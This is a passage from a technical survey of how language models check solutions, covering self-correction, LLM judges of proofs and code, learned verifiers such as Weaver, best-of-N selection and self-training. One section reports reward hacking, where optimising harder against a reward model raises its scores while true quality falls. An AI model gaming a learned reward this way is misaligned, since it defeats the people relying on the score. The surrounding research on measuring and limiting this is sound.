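| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 168 | 82% | 27% | 16% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% | 13% |

Claude 3 Haiku corrected more errors than it detected. A model asked to check its work can do this by solving the problem again and reaching a different answer, without identifying a mistake. Detection and correction are therefore partly separate abilities, but the detection rates are hard to interpret because Li measured them only on wrong answers. A model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%.

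Li draws two stronger conclusions that his data do not support. The first is that stronger models correct a smaller share of their errors. DeepSeek-Chat, the strongest of the three models, corrected 5 of its 30 errors, but the confidence interval for that rate (6% to 35%) includes the rates of both other models. The second is that telling a model where it had located the error made correction worse for all three. It did for two, but DeepSeek-Chat's corrections rose from 5 to 8.

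In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) built the three abilities into a loop. A model solves a problem in separate steps and then judges its solution. If it rejects the solution, it looks for the first wrong step, goes back to the step before it and continues from there. The loop ends when the model accepts a solution or can't find an error. The researchers ran the loop with eight models of 3 to 120 billion parameters on mathematics, science and common-sense questions.

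Over successive rounds, the models rejected a growing share of both wrong and correct solutions. This can happen even if their judgement stays the same. Suppose a model always accepts its correct solutions to three quarters of the problems and always rejects its correct solutions to the rest. In the first round, it accepts 75% of correct solutions, and those leave the loop. In the second round, it rejects every remaining correct solution. Later rounds therefore contain a higher share of problems on which the model misjudges correct solutions, and repeating the check cannot fix those misjudgements.

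Across all rounds, the models flagged 75.7% of wrong solutions and accepted 74.9% of correct ones. The loop corrected 10.8% of the answers that were wrong at the start and made 3.9% of the right ones wrong, so its net effect depends on the starting accuracy. If these two rates stayed the same at every level of accuracy, the loop would gain 5.4 points and lose 2.0 at 50%, gain 1.1 and lose 3.5 at 90%, and break even at about 73%.

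Checking improved slightly when the model wrote questions about the facts and calculations in its solution, answered them without seeing the solution, and then compared its answers with the solution. With this method, models flagged 4 percentage points more of the wrong solutions without rejecting more correct ones. This fits the evidence that a model tends to repeat an error when the text containing it is in its context.

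### Mathematical proofs

Most of these experiments used questions with short answers. A proof is harder to judge, because one invalid step can undermine everything after it and there may be no final answer to compare. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well two leading commercial models of the time, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four smaller open models judged olympiad proofs. Language models had written the proofs, and human experts had graded them. Each model received only the problem and the proof.

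The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. A judge that always gives the same verdict scores 50%. Scores ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the small open models came within about 10 points of the commercial ones. Most of the difference came from flawed proofs, which the small models accepted 13.3 points more often than the commercial models did. Both groups rejected correct proofs at nearly the same rate.

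The small models were also less consistent. Naik and colleagues asked each judge for a verdict three times and counted how often all three agreed. The open models trailed by up to about 25 percentage points. This test is demanding, since a judge that accepts a particular proof nine times out of ten will give three matching verdicts only 73% of the time. But inconsistency is still a practical problem, because whether a proof is accepted then depends partly on chance.

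Naik and colleagues read the small models' mistakes and found two common patterns. Sometimes the judge repeated the flawed argument and accepted it. Other times it supplied a missing step itself and approved the proof as if the proof had included it.

They then had a coding agent search for prompts that would prevent such mistakes. One of the prompts asks the judge to repair the proof and to reject it if the repair is substantial, which makes use of the judge's tendency to fill gaps. For 137 of 140 flawed proofs, at least one of 12 prompts led GPT-OSS-120B to identify the actual error, while the strictest single prompt caught 108. The model evidently had the knowledge needed to find most errors. But some of these prompts led it to reject more than a third of correct proofs.

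A practical judge has to balance the two kinds of error. The final version makes 12 calls with 8 different prompts and accepts a proof if at least 8 calls approve it. This raised Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2% on one of the three datasets, about level with the commercial models. The comparison somewhat favours the small model, since the commercial models had only one call each. Better prompts might have helped them too, since strong judges are also sensitive to wording. A single strict prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points.

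A reference solution makes judging easier. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave judges a correct proof along with the one to grade. On 200 proofs, the open models GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed with the human pass or fail decision 87.5% and 86% of the time, compared with 85.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 84% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The cheap models matched the expensive ones, and GPT-OSS-120B cost about a hundredth as much as Opus. These figures are less impressive than they look, because a judge that failed every proof would have agreed with the human decision 71.5% of the time.

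Grayzel suggests that the reference leaves the judge with less to work out for itself. That is plausible, but Grayzel and Naik and colleagues also used different measures and pass marks. Even when three models had the reference and had to agree, human graders had failed about one in seven of the proofs the models passed.

A judge with high average agreement can also be biased towards certain models. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) describes a benchmark whose developers tried three cheaper models as proof judges, including GPT-OSS-120B, and rejected them because the judges were either too inaccurate or favoured proofs by certain models. If a judge passes 5% of one model's bad proofs and 20% of another's, it can have good overall agreement and still rank the two models in the wrong order.

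Grading on a scale is harder than deciding pass or fail. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors in them, producing 48 flawed or partly flawed proofs with expert grades from 0 to 7. They measured agreement by quadratic weighted kappa,

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}},$$

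where $O_{ij}$ is the number of proofs with expert grade $i$ and model grade $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the number that chance would produce. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. A grade that is off by four points counts sixteen times as much as one that is off by one.

Two human experts reached 0.76. With a reference solution and a marking scheme, every model stayed below 0.70, and without them the best model reached only 0.53. Models often graded too generously. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, gave 1.35 points too many on average, even with the reference solution.

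Ospanov and colleagues raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.45 to 0.63 by having a model argue for each possible grade and then judge how fair each argument was, with more calls spent on the grades that looked most promising. The method needs a reference solution, so it can't help with a problem that nobody has solved. The sample is also small, and planted errors may differ from those that models make naturally. Newer models solve problems better than the models in all of these proof studies, and may well be better judges too.

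### Computer programs

On short programs, current models judge far more accurately. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), six models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, read Python and Java programs they could not run and decided whether each met its written requirement. When asked only for a verdict, they accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 3.7% of the correct ones. When they also had to explain the problem and propose a fix, they accepted 0.8% of the buggy programs and rejected 5.9% of the correct ones.

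Asking for a fix thus makes a model slightly more likely to judge a program buggy. Among 100 programs of which 10 are buggy, it would flag nearly all 10 along with about 5 correct ones, so roughly a third of its warnings would be false alarms. When a model correctly rejected a program, however, its fix passed the tests 93.1% of the time.

These low error rates may not hold for other code. The programs are short, and most come from benchmarks that have been public since 2021, so the models may have seen solutions in training. Farrag also cites RTLReview-Bench, a 2026 test in which 12 models reviewed hardware designs written in Verilog. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. The models reviewing code thus tended to err by rejecting good work, unlike the small models that judged proofs, which tended to accept bad work.

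### Errors in the reference answers

All these error rates depend on knowing which solutions are correct. While repeating an earlier study, Farrag found that the study's tests for one benchmark defined their checks but never ran them, so a wrong result could not make a program fail. After a first audit removed many doubtful programs, Farrag looked for counterexamples to the programs that the models had rejected and found defects in another 79 that had passed the audit. When asked for a fix, the models appeared to reject 20.3% of correct programs under the original labels, but 5.9% under the corrected ones.

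For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from physics specialists, who also supplied the solutions. The researchers at first marked several answers by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as wrong. The specialists then found subtle errors in their own solutions, and after they corrected these, the model's answer was right in each of these cases. Its final score was 49 out of 50. GPT-6 Astra exposed the errors by solving the problems independently and getting different answers, not by reviewing the specialists' work, so the result does not measure how well it judges solutions.

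Such cases are common enough that *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), an expert re-grading of physics benchmarks, separates model errors from two other causes of a bad mark. A grading program may mark a correct answer wrong because it is written in an unfamiliar form, or the problem or its reference solution may be faulty.

Faulty references can make a better judge score below a worse one. Suppose a benchmark labels 1,000 solutions as correct, but 40 of them contain unnoticed errors. A perfect judge would reject those 40 and appear to have a false alarm rate of 4%, while a worse judge that accepted all 1,000 would appear to have a rate of zero. As models improve, a growing share of their apparent mistakes may be errors in the reference. But correcting the reference only where a model disagreed with it, as in the search for counterexamples and the physics study, also introduces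 bias, because errors that the model shares with the reference remain hidden.

### Difficulty, model size and the source of the answer

Judging accuracy depends on the problem, the judge and the model that wrote the answer. *Variation in Verification* separated these factors by having 15 models judge one another's answers to about 4,400 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. It measured a question's difficulty by how often the 15 models got it right.

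Judges readily accepted correct answers on easy questions but accepted them much less often on hard ones, while their success at rejecting wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty. One likely reason is that a judge often solves the problem itself and rejects any answer that differs from its own. On hard problems its own answer is often wrong, so the judge rejects correct answers as well as wrong ones.

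Hard problems are difficult for a verifier in two ways, because fewer candidates are correct and the verifier accepts a smaller share of the correct ones. Suppose that on an easy problem 80% of candidates are correct, and the verifier accepts 95% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Then 93% of the accepted candidates are correct. On a hard problem, perhaps 5% of candidates are correct and the verifier accepts only 60% of them. If it still accepts 30% of the wrong ones, fewer than 10% of the accepted candidates are correct.

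A stronger judge helps most on questions of medium difficulty, where models' ability to judge solutions rose steadily with their ability to solve problems. On easy questions, weak judges did about as well as strong ones, and on hard questions greater ability made little difference until it passed some threshold. At the extremes of difficulty, replacing the small Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o as the verifier brought little additional gain. This pattern may explain why cheap models matched expensive ones at grading proofs when they had a reference solution, which makes judging easier, but fell behind without one.

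The source of the answer mainly affected how well judges detected errors, which are hardest to detect when the answer comes from a strong model or from the judge itself. The low error rates on code come from an easier setting, in which the judges reviewed programs from existing benchmarks rather than their own failed attempts.

To close the selection shortfall on hard problems, a judge must work under all the unfavourable conditions at once. Correct candidates are rare, a strong model wrote the wrong ones, and there is no reference solution. The proof and code studies did not test this case, because their judges scored solutions one at a time rather than picking the right one from a hundred candidates.

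## Choosing among samples with a learned verifier

Most of the judges in these studies were general-purpose language models that graded one solution at a time. Researchers can instead train a network to score a large set of candidate solutions and use the scores to choose among them. On some benchmarks, such verifiers now find most of the correct answers that a model generates. But their false positives limit accuracy, which can stay low on hard problems no matter how many candidates the model generates.

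### What a verifier learns

Best-of-N uses the verifier to score each of the $N$ candidates together with the problem, then returns the one that scores highest. Selection doesn't update either network, so a developer can replace the verifier without retraining the generator.

The verifier's training has to connect its scores to correctness. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI did this for grade-school mathematics by having a language model write many solutions to problems with known answers. They labelled a solution $c = 1$ if its final answer was right and $c = 0$ if it was wrong, and trained a network to output a probability $v$ that minimises

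$$-c\log v-(1-c)\log(1-v).$$

The result is an *outcome reward model*, which learns from the final answer alone.

Many reward models learn from pairs of answers instead. If people preferred an answer with score $s_1$ to one with score $s_0$, training minimises $\log(1+\exp(s_0-s_1))$. This loss depends only on the difference between the scores, and the negative of each score is an energy.

An outcome label gives full credit to a solution in which two mistakes cancel out. A *process reward model* scores every step, and the program combines the step scores into one score for the solution, for example by multiplying them or taking the lowest. If ten steps each score 0.95, multiplying them gives about 0.60. Lightman and colleagues found in 2023 that step labels produced better verifiers than outcome labels on hard mathematics, but people had to label the steps.

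These reward models output a score without generating any text. A *generative verifier* writes a critique of the solution before giving a verdict, so it can redo calculations as part of the critique. *Critique to Verify* (2025) describes generative verifiers trained with reinforcement learning. One with 1.5 billion parameters outperformed majority voting and the other methods compared on five mathematics benchmarks. It was trained on groups of 8 candidates but also worked with 16. Other researchers train a single model both to solve problems and to verify the solutions.

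A verifier that performs well on average can still choose badly, as with yes-or-no verdicts. A common average measure for scores is the AUROC, the chance that a random correct candidate scores higher than a random wrong one. If the AUROC is 95% and the scores of correct and wrong candidates follow bell curves of equal width, a single correct candidate outscores 99 wrong ones only about 44% of the time. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) evaluates selection primarily by best-of-N accuracy, which is how often the highest-scoring of N candidates is correct.

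### Weaver: combining weak verifiers

Brown and colleagues found in 2024 that majority voting and selection by a reward model levelled off well below Pass@K. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that majority voting over Brown and colleagues' Llama 3 8B samples stayed near 43% on MATH, while Pass@K reached 98%. Saad-Falcon and colleagues' system, Weaver, has since come much closer to Pass@K on several benchmarks by combining individually unreliable verifiers.

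Weaver uses 33 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters as verifiers. Some are reward models, and others are language models prompted to act as judges. The judges answer yes or no, but the reward models give scores on different scales, so Weaver rescales each reward model's scores to lie between 0 and 1 and applies a threshold to convert them to accept or reject votes. It uses a small labelled sample, about 1% of the questions, to set the thresholds and estimate the share $\pi$ of candidates that are correct. Weaver also drops verifiers that accept nearly everything or nearly nothing, unless nearly all the candidates are correct or nearly all are wrong.

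The remaining verifiers differ greatly in accuracy, so their votes should not count equally. With plenty of labelled answers, a developer could measure each verifier's accuracy directly. Weaver instead estimates it from how often the verifiers agree. It treats the correctness of each candidate as a hidden (latent) variable and assumes that, once this is fixed, the verifiers err independently. If verifier $i$ accepts a share $\tau_i$ of correct candidates and $\phi_i$ of wrong ones, then

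$$P(i \text{ accepts}) = \pi\tau_i + (1-\pi)\phi_i,$$

$$P(i \text{ and } j \text{ both accept}) = \pi\tau_i\tau_j + (1-\pi)\phi_i\phi_j.$$

Counting the left-hand sides doesn't require knowing any correct answers. Weaver adjusts the unknown rates by gradient descent until the right-hand sides match these counts as closely as possible across all pairs of verifiers.

A small example shows why agreement reveals accuracy. Suppose half the candidates are correct, and each of three verifiers is right with the same probability $a_i$ on correct and wrong candidates. Two verifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong. With $b_i = 2a_i - 1$, their rate of agreement works out to $(1 + b_ib_j)/2$. Say that verifiers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of candidates, 1 and 3 on 58%, and 2 and 3 on 56%. Then

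$$b_1b_2 = 0.48, \qquad b_1b_3 = 0.16, \qquad b_2b_3 = 0.12,$$

so $b_1^2 = 0.48 \times 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64$. This gives $b_1 = 0.8$ and an accuracy of 90% for verifier 1. In the same way, verifiers 2 and 3 turn out to be 80% and 60% accurate. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% would produce exactly the same agreement, however, so the method has to assume that most verifiers are better than chance.

Weaver then works out the odds that a candidate is correct:

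$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\;\prod_{i \text{ accepts}}\frac{\tau_i}{\phi_i}\;\prod_{i \text{ rejects}}\frac{1-\tau_i}{1-\phi_i}.$$

It selects the candidate with the highest odds of being correct. If verifier 1 in the example accepts a candidate and the other two reject it, the odds are $9 \times \tfrac14 \times \tfrac23 = 1.5$, a 60% chance of being correct, even though a majority vote would have rejected it.

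The table gives the main results of Saad-Falcon and colleagues, who sampled 100 candidates per question from Llama 3.3 70B. MATH-500 contains competition math problems, and the other three benchmarks contain multiple-choice questions on science and other academic subjects.

| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 78.0% | 42.9% | 82.6% | 69.9% | 68.4% |
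| Majority vote | 83.0% | 47.4% | 84.1% | 74.4% | 72.2% |
| Ten reward models, unweighted | 75.4% | 41.3% | 88.1% | 71.4% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 94.9% | 90.2% | 87.7% |
| Oracle verifier (Pass@100) | 98.6% | 81.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 91.9% |

By these figures, Weaver's verification gain averages 19.3 points and its selection shortfall is 4.2. It beats majority voting by 15.5 points and the unweighted average by 18.6. The paper's introduction gives different average gains, including 13.5 points over majority voting.

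Weaver's 18.6-point lead over the unweighted average reflects both its weighting and its different set of verifiers. When both methods combined the same verifiers, Weaver led by 2.4 to 10.1 points, so much of its advantage comes from having more or better verifiers.

The GPQA result is also less certain than the others. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report 72.1% for Weaver on GPQA in their main results, but the curves they fitted to the average of five runs level off at 67%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* took the candidate with the highest Weaver score in the data Saad-Falcon and colleagues released and reached only about 43%, no better than a single sample. The reason for the discrepancy is unclear, but GPQA results depend heavily on how the verifiers are prepared, since Weaver's accuracy was only 52.0% when it kept every verifier.

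The shortfall is much larger with a smaller generator. Using Llama 3.1 8B and verifiers of up to 8 billion parameters, Weaver averaged 70.0%, which is 27.4 points below the Pass@100 of 97.4%. Lucky guesses account for some of the gap. On GPQA, which offers four options per question, the model was right in 28% of its samples, hardly better than chance, yet its Pass@100 was 95.2%.

Weaver's independence assumption can also fail, because verifiers share errors. In the released data, the average judge accepted about half of the wrong answers on MATH-500. If eight such judges erred independently, at least six of them would accept the same wrong answer about 15% of the time. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, this happened a third of the time. Because Weaver assumes independence, it treats six such votes as six separate pieces of evidence and can assign a high probability to a wrong answer.

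Running 33 verifiers on every candidate takes a lot of computation, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a scorer with about 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's probability from the text of the problem and the candidate. On GPQA, the scorer retained 98.2% of Weaver's accuracy. By the paper's figures, the computation for 100 candidates fell from 35.35 to 1.01 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of arithmetic operations). This is a 97% reduction, although the abstract gives a figure of up to 99.97%. The researchers trained the scorer on 80% of the questions and tested it on the other 20%, so the result does not show that it would work on a new kind of question.

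### The ceiling that false positives impose

Drawing more candidates seems an obvious way to make up for an imperfect verifier. As before, let $p$ be the share of candidates that are correct, $\tau$ the true positive rate and $\phi$ the false positive rate. The verifier then accepts any given candidate with probability $s = p\tau + (1-p)\phi$. If the program returns a random accepted candidate, and nothing when the verifier accepts none, its accuracy with $N$ candidates is

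$$\underbrace{\frac{p\tau}{p\tau+(1-p)\phi}}_{\text{an accepted answer is correct}}\;\times\;\underbrace{\big(1-(1-s)^N\big)}_{\text{the verifier accepts something}}.$$

Only the second factor depends on $N$, and it can't exceed 1. The first factor is therefore a ceiling.

If a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, the accuracy ceiling is 86% on a problem that the model solves in 40% of its samples and 32% on one that it solves in 5%. On the harder problem, accuracy is 25% with ten candidates and 32% with a hundred or a million. Pass@100 is above 99%, which leaves a selection shortfall of 67 points.

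On hard problems, rejecting wrong answers matters much more than accepting every correct one. A verifier that accepted every correct answer would raise the 32% only to 34%, while cutting the false positive rate from 10% to 0.5% would raise it to about 90%.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) tested this with short Python programs. It used the unit tests from the HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks as verifiers, and much larger sets of tests to decide which programs were correct. Among programs that passed the ordinary tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. For some weak models, even the programs that passed were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so these models cannot catch up with GPT-4o by resampling, even with unlimited computation.

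*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* found higher false positive rates for stronger models, which seems to contradict this, but it defined the rate differently. It measured the share of wrong programs that the tests accepted, which on HumanEval was 31% for GPT-4o and only 1.5% for the much weaker Vicuna-7B. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that were wrong. A stronger model can have a higher rate by the first measure and a lower one by the second, because it writes fewer wrong programs. Suppose a strong model writes correct programs 90% of the time and the tests accept 31% of its wrong ones. Then about 3% of its accepted programs are wrong. For a weak model that is right 10% of the time and has 1.5% of its wrong programs accepted, the figure is about 12%.

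Accuracy also falls from one attempt to the next when problems vary in difficulty. Stroebl and colleagues model this for Llama 3.1 8B, treating 58% of problems as easy and the rest as hard. The generator solves easy problems 87% of the time and hard ones 13% of the time. The tests pass every correct program and reject 75% of wrong ones. If the first program passes, it is correct 84% of the time. If it fails, the problem is probably hard, so a second program that passes is correct only 58% of the time. After two failures, a third program that passes is correct 42% of the time.

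Further attempts can therefore do more harm than good. If the harm from delivering a wrong program equals the benefit of a correct one, the best choice under this model is to stop after two attempts. In the researchers' measurements, when the harm was four times the benefit, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined. When the harm was greater still, it was best to make no attempts.

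These experiments used tests that passed every correct program, but real verifiers also reject some correct answers. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that checkers for mathematics benchmarks often recognise only some of the valid answers. This matters less with many candidates, because another correct one may pass, but it can do more harm when there is only one attempt. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* studied an agent that repaired real software bugs, with a language model checking its patches. Discarding the patches that the checker rated below 0.5 lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because there was no second patch to use instead.

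### Taking the highest score

Choosing at random among accepted candidates ignores differences in their verifier scores. Best-of-$N$ picks the highest-scoring candidate, so its accuracy can be higher or lower than the ceiling for accept/reject selection. As $N$ grows, its accuracy approaches the share of correct answers among the very highest-scoring candidates, so it depends on how reliable the verifier's top scores are.

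The effect is easiest to calculate when quality is a matter of degree. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, suppose that a candidate's true quality $G$ and its score $P$ are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that their correlation is $\rho$. Quality then splits into a part that the score reveals and a part that it does not:

$$G = \rho P + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z,$$

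where $Z$ is independent of the score and averages zero. Best-of-N looks only at the scores, so the chosen candidate's $Z$ still averages zero. Its expected quality is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[G_{\text{chosen}}] = \rho\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(P_1,\dots,P_N)\big].$$

An imperfect verifier achieves a fraction $\rho$ of the gain from a perfect one ($\rho = 1$). For example, the highest of 100 standard normal scores averages about 2.5. With a correlation of 0.5, choosing from 100 candidates therefore improves quality by about 1.25 standard deviations, roughly the same as choosing from 6 candidates with a perfect verifier.

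For very large $N$, a verifier with correlation $\rho$ needs about $N^{1/\rho^2}$ candidates to match a perfect verifier choosing among $N$. At a correlation of 0.5 this is $N^4$, so the formula gives 1,296 candidates to match a perfect verifier choosing among 6. The true number is about a hundred. Reddy M and Karmakar likewise found that the formula greatly overstated the number of candidates needed at small $N$.

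Under these assumptions, more candidates always help, though by less and less. Real scores can behave worse because a verifier's errors may follow a different pattern at the top of the range than in the middle. Suppose half the candidates are correct and their scores are normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The wrong candidates' scores are normal with mean 0 but standard deviation 1.5, because a few of them have features that the verifier greatly overrates. The share of candidates that are correct is then 69% at a score of 2, 37% at 4, and about 12% at 5. The verifier helps when there are a few dozen candidates, but with 400, at least one will typically score above 4, and the program will then return an answer that is more likely wrong than right.

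In 2022, Gao and colleagues described over-optimisation of a learned score, also known as reward hacking. As they optimised harder against a fixed reward model, its scores kept rising, while true quality rose and then fell.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, reproduced the pattern on GSM8K's grade-school problems, with Llama 3.2 3B as the generator and a small general-purpose reward model. Best-of-N accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. To penalise unusual answers, they trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers. Its predictions are poor for unusual answers, so they subtracted a multiple of the prediction error from the reward. With this penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% with 512 candidates.

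The penalty worked almost as well without the reward, with a peak accuracy of 81.3% and a final accuracy of 80.3%. On BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks, the penalty alone reached 22.1% with 512 candidates, compared with 11.0% for the combination and 1.7% for the reward alone. The experiment shows that avoiding strange answers can prevent most of the damage from a poor reward model. It is weaker evidence about verifiers that judge correctness well.

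The decline cannot occur for every score, because under the jointly normal model quality never falls, although *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the rise and fall inevitable for a broad class of selection methods that includes best-of-N. Reddy M and Karmakar also found mixed results when they had verifiers choose among short programs and then ran the programs to measure their true quality. In a small programming language, a simple learned verifier's choices improved up to about 512 candidates and then collapsed. In a much richer language, a similar verifier's choices levelled off instead, and a stronger verifier's choices were still improving at 4,096 candidates.

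Correlation predicted these results poorly. In the richer language, a verifier with a correlation of about 0.50 achieved only 32% of the quality achieved by running the programs. Language models judging real Python code achieved 74%, with a correlation of only 0.12. The 74% is inflated, because even a random choice would get credit for the good programs it happened to pick. Ordinary correlation is also misleading here because it depends on the spacing of the scores, while best-of-N uses only their order. A rank-based version of the calculation predicted the judges' results with a median error of 4 percentage points, compared with 79 for ordinary correlation.

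The judges' errors also mattered more as the number of candidates grew. Claude Haiku 4.5 achieved 84% of the available quality when choosing between 2 programs, but 73% when choosing among 32. The stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 86% to 82%, a drop small enough to be chance. This happened without anyone trying to fool the judges. Among 32 ordinary attempts at a problem, Haiku's largest overestimate averaged 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1.

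### Checking partial answers

A verifier can also guide the generator before an answer is complete. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how many generator calls this could save. Suppose a generator writes $D$ binary digits at random, and the only correct answer is a string of zeros. If the verifier can check only finished strings, one attempt in $2^D$ succeeds, and each attempt takes $D$ calls to the generator, so the expected total is $2^D D$ calls. If an ideal verifier instead checks after each digit whether the string can still become a correct answer, the generator needs two tries per digit on average, or $2D$ calls in total. For 20 digits, that is 40 calls instead of about 21 million.

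This count leaves out the verifier's work, which may be very large. Botta and colleagues also consider a version of subset-sum, where checking a finished answer is easy but finding one is NP-hard. An ideal verifier of partial answers would make the problem easy, since a solver could decide on one number at a time without ever making a wrong choice. Computing this verifier's outputs must therefore be NP-hard too.

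A trained verifier will also make mistakes, and they accumulate. In the 20-digit example, suppose the verifier wrongly accepts a bad digit 5% of the time. Each digit is then correct with probability $1/1.05$, or about 95%, and the whole string with probability of only 38%. To limit the effect of these mistakes, Botta and colleagues use backtracking: when the verifier rejects a partial answer, the program erases the last few tokens and generates them again, choosing the most likely token each time. They trained a verifier for a task in which the language model CodeLlama writes test cases for Python functions, and found that backtracking improved accuracy, diversity and efficiency.

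Process reward models measure something slightly different from what the ideal verifier does. A language model can detect a wrong step and start again, so almost any partial solution could still lead to a correct answer. A useful score therefore has to estimate whether the latest step is right, or how likely the model is to succeed from there. Both are harder to define than whether a string of digits can still become all zeros.

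### Raising the ceiling

The ceiling depends on the generator and verifier, so a better verifier raises it. Formal proof checkers have essentially no false positives, and Stroebl and colleagues conclude that researchers should develop more accurate verifiers. *T1* (2025) proves that, in the simple case where a generator gives one of two answers with equal probability, a less noisy verifier makes best-of-$N$ more accurate for any $N \geq 2$. The paper proposes using external tools to filter out wrong solutions before the verifier scores them.

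A second verifier can also help, provided it makes different mistakes. In the earlier hard problem, 5% of candidates are correct and a verifier with error rates of 10% has a ceiling of 32%. If two such verifiers err independently and both must accept, the ceiling rises to 81%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the ceiling rises only to 45%. This is consistent with Weaver's results, where increasing the number of verifiers from one to 15 added as much as 8.5 points, but each new verifier tended to add less than the one before.

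Similarly, taking a majority vote among more judges raises the ceiling only if it multiplies the acceptance rate of correct answers by a larger factor than that of wrong ones. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* compared one judge call with nine, drawing each time from the same eight judges. On GPQA, the nine-call vote accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more correct ones, and accuracy with 64 candidates rose by 4.8 points. On MATH-500, where many wrong answers were accepted by most of the judges, the vote accepted 5% more wrong answers and 3% more correct ones, and accuracy barely changed.

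Developers can also retrain a verifier on its own mistakes. Reddy M and Karmakar ran the programs that their verifier had scored highest and added the results to its training data as labels. In their richer artificial language, 300 of these labels improved selection more than 3,000 labels for random programs, because they identified wrong programs that the verifier had scored too highly. The advantage disappeared on real Python code, where the initial verifier was so weak that labels for its top-scoring programs added little useful information. Rescaling its scores to match the true success rates would not have helped, because the candidates would have stayed in the same order.

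## Training a language model to check its own work

Choosing among finished samples does not change the model that generated them. A developer can instead train the model on its own judgments of its solutions, so that it generates more solutions it would accept. The result is still an ordinary autoregressive model with no separate energy function, so an energy-based method has to close more of the gap than this training does to be worth using.

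### The loop and its limit

Each round of the loop that Song and colleagues describe has three steps. The model samples many solutions to each problem, judges each one, and trains on those it accepted. If $f_t$ is the model after $t$ rounds, then

$$J(f_{t+1}) - J(f_t) \;\ge\; \text{gap}(f_t, f_t) - \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the accuracy lost because training reproduces the accepted solutions imperfectly. A round can therefore be relied on to help only if the verification gain exceeds $\varepsilon$. There is no gain if all the samples are the same, or if the verdicts have nothing to do with correctness.

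Further rounds of the loop also tend to improve the model less. Suppose a model judges its own solutions as well as the verifier in the earlier example, which raised the share of correct ones from 40% to 67%. Perfect retraining then brings the model's accuracy to 67%. If the model judges each solution afresh in every round, with the same error rates, a second round raises accuracy to 86% and a third to 95%. But if it always gives the same verdict on the same solution, the retrained model writes only solutions it will accept, so the second round rejects nothing and accuracy stays at 67%.

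Real judges fall between these extremes. If a fixed judge accepts solution $y$ with probability $a(y)$, then $t$ rounds of perfect retraining give

$$p_t(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p_0(y \mid x)\, a(y)^t.$$

The solution that the judge accepts at the highest rate eventually dominates, whether or not it is correct. Suppose the right answer starts with a probability of 20% and a single wrong answer has the other 80%, and the judge accepts the right answer 60% of the time and the wrong one 90% of the time. After three rounds, the right answer's probability falls to 7%, and Pass@10 on that problem falls from 89% to 51%.

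### Repeated rounds

Song and colleagues ran the loop on GSM8K with four Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models wrote out their reasoning before each verdict. The verification gain fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all four sizes. With multiple-choice verification, the 7-billion-parameter model's gain was almost gone after one round.

The answers also became less varied. Pass@K rose over the rounds when $K$ was small but fell when $K$ was large, so the models became more likely to be right at the first attempt and less likely to include a right answer among many attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognise rare correct solutions, so self-training made them less likely to produce those solutions. They found the same pattern on the harder MATH problems.

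After the first round, the two smaller models improved by more than their verification gain because they had learned to put answers in the required format. Someone comparing only accuracy before and after training would have attributed this extra improvement to self-judgement.

### Majority vote as the reward

Shafayat and colleagues used a vote instead of written verdicts. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, rewarded the solutions that gave the most common final answer. The training did not use the correct answers. On two of three sets of training problems, the model did about as well on new competition problems as one trained with the correct answers. Its peak accuracy was roughly double the original on all three.

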